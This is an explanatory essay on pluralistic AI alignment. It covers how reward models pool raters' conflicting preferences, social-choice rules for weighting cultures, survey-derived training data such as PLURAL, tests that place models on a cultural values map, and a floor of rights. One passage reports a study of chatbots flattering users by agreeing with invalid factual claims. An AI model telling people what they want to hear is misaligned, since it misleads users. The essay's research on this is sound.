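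The prompts also limit what a more varied sample can show. The researchers had Llama write ready-made prompts and told it to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could bring up religion or politics in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged each of those. The dataset therefore has the least overlap between raters on the topics where culture probably matters most.

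### How one reward model counts votes

The mix of raters affects the trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and fine-tuned seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and the gap between white and Black raters' feedback was about the same. Women's feedback reduced toxicity by 3.4 points more than men's. Another language model did the scoring, so "better" partly reflects that model's values, but the differences in scores still show that the feedback changed the models' behaviour.

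Most training doesn't keep groups apart, however. In the example of the frail mother, suppose that 70% of raters come from a group whose members choose response A, the one about duty, with probability 0.8. The other 30% come from a group whose members choose it with probability 0.2. An ordinary reward model has no information about who made each choice, so it learns from the overall rate:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

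The Bradley–Terry formula turns this rate into a gap between the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

If the developer recruits equal numbers from the two groups, their votes cancel out, so the overall rate is 0.5 and the gap is zero. A reward model trained on only one group would have learned a gap of 1.39, in favour of A for one group and B for the other. Trained on both, it scores A and B equally, and the chatbot keeps whatever tendency it had before.

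When the gap isn't zero, later training can magnify it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on alignment as a voting problem, give a formula for the ideal result of training, which for two responses comes to

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(t × gap)

where t is how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either response, a gap of 0.49 makes it give A 62% of the time when t is 1, 92% when t is 5 and 99% when t is 10. A modest majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the chatbot's answers.

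The choice of candidate responses can also change the result of the vote. With enough data and no limits on the scores it can assign, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by how often each one wins against the other candidates on average. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. It favours compromises that most people find acceptable, but it is sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, so A ranks first. The developer then adds a wordier copy of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 40% against A and 100% against its copy, an average of 70%. Without any change in raters' preferences, B moves into first place. Temperature sampling often produces near-copies, which is another reason to ask for distinct responses.

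### What pooled choices hide

A pooled rate also hides how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of people choose A with probability 0.72, and the other 30% choose B with probability 0.95. Then 52% of all choices are for A, so a pooled reward model gives A the higher score. But if we calculate the reward gap between A and B for each group and average the gaps, weighted by population, B leads by 0.22 because the smaller group's preference is much stronger. This assumes, as the Bradley–Terry model does, that people who feel strongly choose more consistently. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that finding the model with the highest average reward may require rater identities or group labels, which are often missing.

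Asking each person for more than one comparison helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. If half of all choices are for A, either everyone is indifferent or two groups disagree. If the developer asks each person twice and the two answers are independent, indifferent people will choose the same response both times 50% of the time. Members of two equal groups that choose A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 will do so 68% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preference types in a population. The developer only has to record which choices came from the same rater.

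Some developers discard disagreement before training by collecting several ratings of each item and keeping only the majority's. When Ali and colleagues kept all the individual ratings instead, toxicity fell by about 53% more than with majority voting. Some of that advantage may come from having more training data, since each item had about three ratings and majority voting reduces them to one. All the prompts also concerned gender. But keeping the individual ratings requires no extra annotation, and no later method can recover the minority's view once a developer discards them.

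### Training with conflicting preferences

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to a single pooled reward model. The table shows what idealised versions of some of them would do in the example with groups of 70% and 30%.

| Method | What the chatbot answers | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model, strong training | Nearly always A | Nothing about raters |
| Nash learning | Always A | Nothing about raters |
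| Reward ensemble | A 62% of the time | Nothing about raters |
| Random dictatorship | A 70% of the time | Which choices came from the same rater |
| Maximin training | A half of the time | Each rater's group |
| Group-aware training | A for the larger group, B for the smaller | Each rater's group and each user's group |
| Personalisation | Whichever the user seems to prefer | The user's own choices |

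Nash learning looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, rather than giving each response a score. This is useful when majority preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because it then spreads its answers across all three. With only two responses, it chooses the one the majority prefers.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a reward ensemble, a set of reward models that together reproduce the observed split without sorting raters into groups. If the chatbot picks one of these models at random each time, some of its answers will reflect minority preferences. But fewer users get what they want. In the example, a random user would receive the response their group favours 55% of the time, compared with 70% if the chatbot always gave A. Variety across answers is valuable to someone who wants story ideas, but much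 less so to someone who asks one question about her mother.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compared several voting rules on real preferences, including those of 2,387 Community Alignment raters. One rule, random dictatorship, follows the preferences of a randomly chosen rater, so nobody gains by lying about theirs. Another maximises the average benefit. Under both rules, as under ordinary pooled training, some raters ended up worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. The researchers also derive rules that maximise the average benefit while capping the harm to any person or group, though only the group cap needs cultural labels.

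Maximin training builds a separate reward model for each group and then improves the outcome for whichever group is worst off. Larger groups don't get more weight, so the example ends in an even split if the developer puts both groups' scores on the same scale. People's choices between responses can't determine that scale. Group size still affects how well the reward model learns what a group wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment with film reviews in which the majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked short ones. The minority fared badly until it supplied about 20% of the data. Their own method uses everyone's choices to learn features common to all groups, and uses each group's choices to learn only how much weight that group gives those features. It raised win rates by up to 20%.

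The 20% threshold comes from one small experiment, and the underlying theory suggests that the number of choices from a group matters more than its share of the total. This is a good reason to recruit extra raters from small groups, as equal allocation does. The extra raters also give their group more weight in a pooled reward model, whereas in maximin training they only make the estimate of the group's preferences more accurate.

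### Different answers for different users

All the methods so far give every user the same chatbot. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show that if two equal groups want opposite responses, no single policy can satisfy more than half of users on average, while a chatbot that can identify each user's group can satisfy everyone. Their algorithm allows groups to overlap, so a young Brazilian woman can count as young, Brazilian and female at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice of coffees would have been 28% better than what Nash learning provided, but only 8% better than what their algorithm provided.

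The gain depends on how well cultural labels predict preferences. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer A. Giving everyone the same answer satisfies 50% of users, while giving each group its majority's choice satisfies 80%. If the figures are 60% and 40%, giving each group its majority's choice satisfies only 60%. Cultural labels may often be closer to the second case, since preferences in Zhang and colleagues' survey differed little between countries. A developer could instead group raters who make similar choices, then check whether those groups match positions on the cultural map.

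Personalisation goes furthest, learning from each user's own choices. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the drawbacks of averaging add up across preferences. If 70% of people agree on each of five unrelated matters, such as formality or length, only 17% are in the majority on all five. Personalisation needs no cultural labels, though a chatbot could use a user's country as a first guess at their preferences until it has seen enough of their choices.

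A chatbot may learn to tell people what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looks for this tendency in Community Alignment's American raters. In 375 comparisons involving an invalid factual claim, raters picked the more agreeable response 29% of the time and the less agreeable one 19% of the time (in the rest, the two responses were equally agreeable). On contested claims about the users themselves, raters favored the less agreeable response by 14 points. So people don't always reward flattery, but developers should still keep chatbots from adapting to a user's plain errors of fact.

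A chatbot can also include the disagreement in its answer. It could tell the woman with the frail mother why many people feel bound to take a parent in, and why many others think it reasonable not to. Wu and Bodhwani call this Overton pluralism, and distinguish it from following a perspective the user specifies and from matching how often each view occurs in a population. This approach doesn't require labelling the user, but the developer still needs varied raters to find out which views the answer should include and whether the people who hold them recognise the description. Only four of the studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria pursued this aim, and all four checked their answers against a whole population, not against separate countries or subgroups.

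## Can the values survey supply the training data and check the result?

A developer who can't recruit raters in Zimbabwe can still download Zimbabweans' answers to a values survey. Researchers have used the Integrated Values Surveys both to create preference data without raters and to place finished models on the cultural map. Both uses assume that questionnaire answers show how a person would judge a real response, or how a model would write one, and the evidence for that is mixed.

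### From survey answers to preference pairs

The synthetic dataset PLURAL draws on a survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the questions into 59 groups, keeping together questions that interviewers ask together, such as those about the qualities children should learn. They kept the 41 groups that concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal faith or practice, because the answers don't help determine what a chatbot should recommend. Some of the ten questions behind the map probably don't meet this standard, since happiness and trust in other people are not views about how to behave.

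A language model then receives one person's demographic details, one group of questions and that person's answers. It writes five requests for advice that such a person might send to a chatbot, each with a preferred response that fits the answers and another that goes against them. A second prompt expands each response to normal chatbot length without changing its position. The work is split at random among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred response advises against it.

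The first release of PLURAL covers 100 people in each of 20 countries. The researchers count roughly 500,000 pairs, but five pairs per person for each of 41 groups would make 410,000. The training files have about 18,000 pairs per country, which fits the lower figure better. At either size, PLURAL is larger than Community Alignment and includes countries that no collection of human ratings covers well.

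Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the synthetic data preserves the differences between countries found in the survey answers. They trained a simple classifier to guess the country of each of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time when using the survey answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. For the synthetic data, they turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the dispreferred response's numbers from the preferred one's, and averaged the differences for each person. The classifier was right 78.0% of the time when using these averages.

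The subtraction should cancel local colour that appears in both responses, but some may remain. The models that wrote the scenarios evidently had each person's location, because the scenarios mention places such as Matabeleland in Zimbabwe. If a model's argument for the preferred side sounds more "Zimbabwean", the classifier can pick up the model's associations with Zimbabwe instead of the person's answers. A developer could test this by swapping answers between people from different countries, keeping their demographic details the same, and checking which country the classifier predicts.

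The researchers also read 50 pairs and judged that 98% matched the person's survey answers. Some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Reading the pairs can show that a response follows from an answer, but not that the person would have chosen it. Someone who tells an interviewer that family comes first might still prefer the response that suggests a care home for the frail mother.

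The closest evidence on this comes from *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026). Dang, Kieu and Masud rewrote ten survey topics as everyday dilemmas, then asked 65 Vietnamese people both the original questions and the dilemmas. On six topics, people's survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the dilemmas. With so few people, the study could easily have missed weaker links on the other four, but a developer shouldn't assume that survey answers are related to people's choices on every topic.

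PLURAL is also entirely in English. Agarwal and colleagues chose this so that differences in language wouldn't obscure differences in values, which is reasonable for an experiment but riskier for a product that people will use in Hindi or Portuguese. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval* that in their earlier study, changing the language often altered a model's answers more than switching models did.

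### What training on PLURAL changed

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries. They tested these versions on 900 open-ended dilemmas based on GLOBE, the study of managers' cultural values. GPT-5 Mini scored each answer from 1 to 7 on one of GLOBE's nine dimensions, such as how much the answer favours rewarding performance. The error is the average gap between each version's scores and its country's published scores.

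The error fell most for India, by 27.7% (from 1.304 to 0.943), and least for Japan, by 15.7%. The 27.7% is measured against the untrained model, although the abstract describes it as relative to "strong baselines". Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%. To see whether the survey answers mattered, the researchers also generated Indian pairs from invented character descriptions. Training on about 5,000 of these pairs reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for about 5,000 pairs based on survey respondents. For Brazil, two models from another family improved by only 6% to 7%.

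Most of the improvement was probably not specific to a country. The Indian model must have moved at least 0.36 from the original, because its error fell by that much. Yet the five trained models ended up only 0.089 apart on average, about 18% of the 0.494 average distance between the countries themselves. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses, instead of using DPO, raised this to 30%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the data contain differences that training fails to preserve. A developer who paid for a careful sample across the map could lose most of its variety in the same way.

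The remaining error for India, 0.943, is also nearly twice the typical gap between two countries. Some of that error may come from comparing an AI judge's scores with managers' questionnaire answers, since the judge and the managers may use the 1-to-7 scale differently.

Human evaluators gave more encouraging results. In the first comparison, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan saw answers from the trained and untrained models and picked the one more typical of their country's values. The trained model won 66% of the time overall. It won 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not statistically significant. The other 72 evaluators, in India and Brazil, compared PLURAL with training on Community Alignment. PLURAL won 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil, and its overall lead was not significant.

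All of these comparisons used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. This selection makes differences easier to see but probably overstates how often a user would notice one. The evaluators also said which response better matched their own values, which is closer to preference data. The researchers left those answers out because the samples were too small to represent a country, but the same objection applies to the answers they did report. One Japanese evaluator explained that society values harmony, while they personally put more weight on individual expression.

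### Placing a model on the map

The survey can also locate a model among countries. Tao and colleagues did this for five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model to answer as an average human being, asked it the ten questions, and applied the same calculation to its answers as to people's. For most of the models, they repeated this with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the positions. All five models were on the self-expression side. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

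Naming a country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from that country from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43 for Finland, so naming Finland made the model's answers less like those of Finns. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations.

Nguyen and Ahmad tested how steady such positions are. They asked 12 models the ten questions with 30 different prompts, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question they computed

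noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of answers to the repeated prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the differences between models. This happened in 49 of the 117 model–question pairs that could be scored, or 42%. Questions about abortion were the noisiest.

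The formula is deliberately strict. If σ_seed is 0.3, σ_prompt is 0.9 and σ_models is 1, the ratio is 1.2, which fails. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.9²), or 0.95, which would pass. The formula also defines signal as the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gives nearly the same liberal answer, a little noise is enough to fail the test, even though all of them are far from Pakistan. So the 49 failures mean that researchers often can't tell models apart by these answers. They are weaker evidence against the broader finding, since all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed on the self-expression side under the neutral prompt.

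Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units. Nguyen and Ahmad compare this shift to the distance between countries. The comparison is fair on their own map, but that map's units are probably larger than the published map's. Averaging over wordings, as Tao and colleagues did, reduces random noise but wouldn't remove a shift caused by a tone that all the wordings share. Two models couldn't be placed on the map because they refused some questions. One of them, AceGPT, was built for Arabic speakers and refused the question on national pride.

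### Unstable answers or sensible ones?

The problem extends beyond the Inglehart–Welzel map. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models survey questions and made changes that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the options. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

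They also re-examined a report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model chose "no preference" in every comparison. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it ranked the countries. A developer who used only the four-point scale would conclude that the model was biased, even though that scale had no option for treating the countries equally.

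A good average match can mislead too. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with survey respondents. One set-up of a Mistral model came closest to Americans' average answers, with a mean squared difference of 0.022. When Libovický used the model's most likely answers instead of sampling, the difference rose to 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

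Libovický also measured whether the same answers, such as support for religion in public life and the view that mothers of young children should stay at home, went together in the model as in people. The model's averages were roughly right, but its answers did not go together as people's did. The best-matching set-up was 1.62 from Americans on this measure, while human populations were at most 0.95 from one another.

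Rankings of models seem more stable than their exact scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with a choice between two defensible actions from opposite ends of one of the map's axes. On average, models chose the more secular or emancipative action 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% when judging somebody else's behaviour. The rankings still agreed across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings more than expected by chance. The top and bottom of the rankings were fairly stable, but one model in between went from 19th to 4th on one axis when its role changed.

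A developer could therefore use scenarios like these to check whether training moved a model in the intended direction, provided the conditions stay the same. The scenarios can't show which country the model resembles, because no people have answered them. The secular or emancipative action was also the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios the researchers could classify automatically. The order never changed in the main test, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal than it is.

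*Repertoires, Not Scores* disputes the assumption that a model's values ought to be stable. It argues that culturally competent people draw on different values in different settings, so a model that does the same may be doing well. Its proposed measure of persistence is the shift in a model's answers after a relevant change to the setting, divided by the shift after an irrelevant change. If moving a dilemma from family to work changes a model's answers by 0.20, and reordering the options changes them by 0.05, the ratio is 4.

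This is a good answer to some of Didenko and colleagues' results, since advising a friend differs from acting on their behalf. It doesn't help with most of what Khan and colleagues found, because culture doesn't explain why an answer would change when the options are listed in reverse order.

### Testing on the questions used for training

A developer could choose raters by their answers to the ten questions, train a model on data derived from those questions, and then use the same questions to measure success. The model might match Egypt's position on the map exactly because it had learned how Egyptians answer a questionnaire, yet still give the woman with the frail mother the same answer as before.

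*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) shows how this can happen without any training. The researchers described 93,312 imaginary people by ten traits, including happiness, trust and national pride, taken mainly from the map's questions. A language model then answered the map's ten questions as each person. Very happy, trusting characters landed closer to self-expression, and unhappy, distrustful ones closer to survival. These results mostly show that the model followed its instructions. The researchers also gave the characters a separate questionnaire about morality, which is a more independent test.

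One remedy is to hold back some questions for testing. Abels and colleagues built their simulated respondents from the map's ten questions and tested them on other questions from the World Values Survey. In ten countries, most of them at the edges of the map, this method usually predicted average answers better than naming the country or listing demographic traits. The result shows that the map's questions carry information about other attitudes. But the same people answered both sets of questions in the same interview, so their answering habits could affect both.

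Using a different framework, as Agarwal and colleagues did with GLOBE, goes further because both the questions and the people are different. But GLOBE's scores come from about 17,300 middle managers, who may not share their compatriots' views on hierarchy or ambition. Another weakness of the study is that GPT-5 Mini generated part of the training data and then judged the results. Two other models gave very similar scores, but one of them, DeepSeek-v3.2, had also generated training data. The problem is limited because the judge scored answers on a cultural dimension and didn't have to decide how Indian they were. Using a judge from an unrelated company, and checking it against people in each country, would limit the problem more.

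Countries also resemble one another enough to make some tests too easy. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), for example, scores a model by correlating the share of its answers that favour each topic with the share in a population. Most pairs of countries in the study correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that perfectly copied the wrong country could still get a high score. Testing each national version of a model against every country would show whether it fits its own country best.

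### Open-ended writing and human judges

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, so a better test is to examine what it writes in response to other requests. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) identifies values such as duty or personal ambition in texts by people in a culture, then compares how often each value appears in those texts and in a model's writing. Across 12 models and four cultures, this comparison predicted other culturally related behaviour better than existing methods.

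Such tests can find errors that a map position does not show. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and GPT-4o drew from stories. The model expressed common values such as security and benevolence too often, and rarer ones such as power, achievement and pleasure not often enough. Earlier research suggests that cultures differ most in how much they endorse the less popular values, so this error would make a model's writing more similar across cultures. However, language models labelled the values in these morals, and human readers might have labelled them differently.

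The most direct check is to have people judge responses to requests like their own, in their own language. They should say which response they prefer and, separately, which is more typical of their country. If the trained model wins only on the second question, it may have learned a stereotype. The judges should be new people, recruited without regard to their answers to the ten questions, so that the test doesn't repeat the sampling scheme's omissions.

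A developer needs about 780 independent judgements per country to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 55% from 50%, which is more than most studies collect. In the PLURAL study, forty Brazilians judged ten dilemmas each, giving 400 judgements. These count as fewer than 400 independent judgements because each person judged several dilemmas and each dilemma came up repeatedly.

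The same panel could compare sampling schemes. A developer would train one model on ratings from people sampled by an East–West split and another on ratings from the same number of people sampled across the map of cultural values. Both groups would rate the same candidate responses to the same prompts. People in countries that supplied no raters for either model would then choose between the models' answers.

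## Whose values should count, and in what proportion?

Testing two sampling schemes on new users would show which one gives more people answers they like. It would leave open the moral questions of whether a population of 100 million should have as much influence as one of 1.6 billion, and what a developer should do when most people in a country prefer an answer that hurts some of their neighbours.

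### Rules for sharing out influence

Suppose three cultural zones have 1,600 million, 400 million and 100 million people. Three possible rules fit one formula, in which N is a zone's population:

share of zone h = N_h^a / (N₁^a + N₂^a + N₃^a)

Every person has the same weight if a is 1, and every zone has the same weight if a is 0. Setting a to 1/2 is a compromise that makes the shares proportional to the square roots of the populations (40, 20 and 10). The table also includes a rule that counts only chatbot users, who are assumed to make up 20%, 60% and 90% of the populations of the three zones. The last column assumes that 40%, 60% and 90% of people in the zones prefer response A, which emphasizes duty in the frail mother example.

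| Rule | Zone of 1,600 million | Zone of 400 million | Zone of 100 million | Overall support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | 76% | 19% | 5% | 46% |
| Square root of population | 57% | 29% | 14% | 53% |
| Equal weight per zone | 33% | 33% | 33% | 63% |
| Equal weight per user | 49% | 37% | 14% | 54% |

Equal weight per person has the simplest defence, which is that nobody's view should matter less because many of their neighbours share it. There is also a technical argument, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain before criticising it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a decision-maker who prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody else does. If all of them share the same beliefs and obey the standard axioms of rational choice, the decision-maker's preferences must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

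U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

U₁(x) is how good outcome x is for the first person, U₂(x) is how good it is for the second, and so on. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining a chooser who might turn out to be anybody and cares only about the average result.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies John Rawls's version of this thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that they might favour rules that protect whoever ends up worst off. Suppose one chatbot suits 80% of people in each of the two larger zones and 10% in the smallest, while another suits 70%, 70% and 60%. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first because it suits 77% of people overall, compared with 70% for the second, but a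 more cautious chooser who worries about being born in the smallest zone takes the second. Imagining a fair chooser therefore determines the weights only once we also decide how much risk that person should accept.

Equal weight per zone protects small cultures, but it makes each person in the smallest zone count 16 times as much as a person in the largest. The weights also depend on how the zones are drawn. If researchers split the largest zone into two zones of 800 million, its people's combined share rises from 33% to 50% under equal weight per zone, and from 57% to 65% under the square-root rule. Under equal weight per person, it stays at 76%. A developer could instead group people by their own answers and give each group's value position equal weight, but would still have to decide how different two outlooks must be to count separately.

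Weighting by users is appealing because they read the answers, but it can leave out other people the answers affect. The frail mother has to live with the advice her daughter receives, even if she has never used a chatbot herself. And if people in one zone dislike the answers and leave, their zone loses weight, which can make the next model suit them even less. Counting everyone the system affects would avoid this feedback loop, but some of those people are not yet born and can't be recruited.

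The remaining option is to give extra weight to the people an answer is most likely to harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support this for judgements of harmfulness, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and 80% of its members object to a coded slur that only 5% of other people recognise. Fewer than 9% of people object overall, so a majority vote would allow the slur. To reach 50%, a developer would have to count each member more than 28 times as heavily as anyone else, which would distort the results on every unrelated question. A veto is more precise, because the developer blocks only the answers that most of the group objects to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a similar veto for copyright holders over a chatbot that copies their work.

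A veto needs a definition of harm that requires more than being upset, because some people will say that a chatbot harms them by speaking kindly to a gay couple. A veto also leaves most questions open, so a developer would still need a general rule for those. Equal weight per person is probably the best default, because it doesn't depend on how anyone draws the boundaries between groups. A developer who adopts it can still recruit extra raters from small groups and reduce their weights afterwards, though this makes the overall estimates somewhat less precise for a given number of raters.

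### Does it matter how many people hold a value?

Weighting by population assumes that a value deserves more influence when more people hold it. This is nearly always right for conventions, because the polite way to address a stranger in Japanese is more or less whatever Japanese speakers consider polite. The case is weaker for moral questions. Gabriel points out that people can be mistaken, and that many in the past accepted serious injustices, so evidence about what people believe doesn't establish what an AI system ought to do.

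A large majority might still be evidence that a view is correct. If 1,001 people judge a question independently, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. But if each has a 49% chance, the majority will be wrong equally often, and nobody can check which case applies to a disputed moral question. People who learned a rule from the same schools and scriptures also don't judge it independently, so a billion of them may provide little more evidence than a few hundred.

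Developers have other reasons to take widely held values into account. A chatbot that reflects common values will satisfy more people, and Gabriel notes that democratic votes can give a rule legitimacy because the people who live under it have endorsed it. Preference data provide only the first benefit, because raters who are paid £9 an hour to compare two answers haven't voted on how chatbots should treat other people.

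Giving every value position equal weight, regardless of how many people hold it, overcorrects. If a developer gives nine positions equal weight and only 1% of people hold one of them, each of those people has about 11 times the average influence, whether the position is that of a strict monastic order or of people who admire a genocide. The number of people who hold a view helps predict how often a chatbot's users will express it, but it is a weaker guide to how far the chatbot should adopt it.

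### Preferences as a stand-in for values

The weights given to people's choices also matter less if those choices are a poor record of what people value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers that cite four influential alignment papers, and kept 94 in which human values were a central concern. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values the model should follow.

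At least two of the researchers read each paper. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the rates they list for individual questions average 70%. Agreement was 86% on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, so the 82% figure is fairly reliable. It was only 53% on whether a paper's account of values was "thin" (abstract and calculating) or "thick" (rooted in a social setting), so their finding that just 3% were thick deserves little confidence. The sample also leans towards preferences, because three of the four starting papers have human preferences or feedback in their titles.

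Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful information about values but shouldn't be the target of training. What people say they prefer also depends on the question. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories, but the same people might oppose it if asked to consider what is legal and fair. Developers could therefore ask raters separately what they would like for themselves and what a chatbot ought to do.

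Circumstances affect preferences too. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and want less. A woman in a town with no care homes might prefer the response about duty because the alternative isn't available to her. Lundgren (2015), in *Knowledge production and the World Values Survey*, makes a similar criticism of the survey behind the map. Suppose two people have to wait outdoors for an hour, one at −20 degrees and the other at 20, and each can have a blanket or a book. The first will probably take the blanket and the second the book, but that doesn't mean only the second cares about intellectual stimulation.

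This is a serious problem for the survival–self-expression axis, which is based partly on whether people put stable prices ahead of free speech. Inglehart and Welzel partly answer it in their 2005 book, where they report that generations in rich countries keep distinctive values as they age. This suggests that conditions in youth have lasting effects and that survey answers reflect more than the respondent's current situation. The distinction between values and circumstances matters less for a developer than for Lundgren, because a chatbot should recommend the blanket to someone who is freezing, whatever that person's deeper values are. But preferences that depend on circumstances go out of date when the circumstances change.

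### Sampling a view without endorsing it

Recruiting raters from every part of the map doesn't commit a developer to moral relativism, the view that whatever a culture approves of is right for that culture. A developer can ask people what they think without agreeing with them. Suppose 60% of a panel believes that adult children must take in their frail parents. The developer could use this result to help the chatbot describe the view accurately alongside others, without favouring it. Raising the score of answers that tell a user to take her mother in would favour the view, so it needs a separate justification.

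Rawls gives a reason to sample broadly that doesn't depend on relativism. As Gabriel explains, Rawls thought that people who reason carefully and in good faith will continue to disagree about how to live. Even a developer who had found the correct moral theory could not expect to convince everyone by argument, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair, and rejects the idea that local popularity is enough to make a conception of justice acceptable.

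Someone who believes in objective moral truth has another reason to sample widely, because raters from elsewhere may notice an error that local raters all share. A consistent relativist has little reason to pool raters from different cultures, because if each culture's values are right for its own members, an average across cultures isn't right for anyone.

### When a majority's values threaten a minority

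Two of the ten questions behind the map ask whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. In some countries, most people answer that homosexuality is never justifiable. Suppose a young man in one of these countries tells a chatbot that he is gay and asks whether to tell his parents. One candidate response helps him think about his safety. Another urges him to suppress his feelings and offers to help him inform his family's religious leader. If 85% of local raters prefer the second response, faithfully representing his country would mean giving him that response.

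Changing a country's weight doesn't help minorities within it. If 5% of its raters are gay, the other raters outnumber them 19 to 1 whether the country has a tenth of the total influence or a third. Giving more weight to an underrepresented cultural zone could make things worse for its minorities, since most of the extra influence goes to the local majority. Gay people may also be reluctant to identify themselves, so the developer may not know how many are in the sample.

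Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, points out that many preferences concern how other people live, including their sexuality, and that counting these automatically can restrict those people's freedom. A developer could respond by counting only preferences about how the chatbot treats the rater. A religious rater could then ask for answers that respect her faith, but could not decide what the chatbot tells a gay stranger. Some cases are less clear, such as a father's views on what a chatbot tells his 15-year-old.

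The survey answers also do not establish what people want from a chatbot, since someone who thinks homosexuality is never justifiable may still want the chatbot to keep the young man's secret. The 85% figure is invented, and a developer should find out the real one before assuming that a zone's values conflict with its minorities' safety on a particular request.

Abortion is harder, because many opponents believe that it kills someone, so they don't regard their view as a preference about other people's private lives. A rule against causing harm can't resolve this while people disagree about whom abortion harms. Inglehart and Welzel argue that traditional societies condemn both abortion and homosexuality because they appear to threaten childbearing within the family, on which survival once depended. This may explain why the norms are common in those societies, but it doesn't show whether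 they are justified.

### A floor of rights

One solution is to set a floor, a short list of rights that no majority of raters can override. The developer removes any candidate response that violates one of these rights, and raters choose among the rest. In the young man's case, the floor would exclude the offer to inform the religious leader even if every rater preferred it. Raters from his country would still be valuable, because they know best whether telling his parents is dangerous and how to discuss it in terms he would recognise.

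Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for such principles. They have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, who accept them for different reasons. Some believe life is sacred, while others see rights as a contract between citizens and the state or as a proven way to prevent suffering. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

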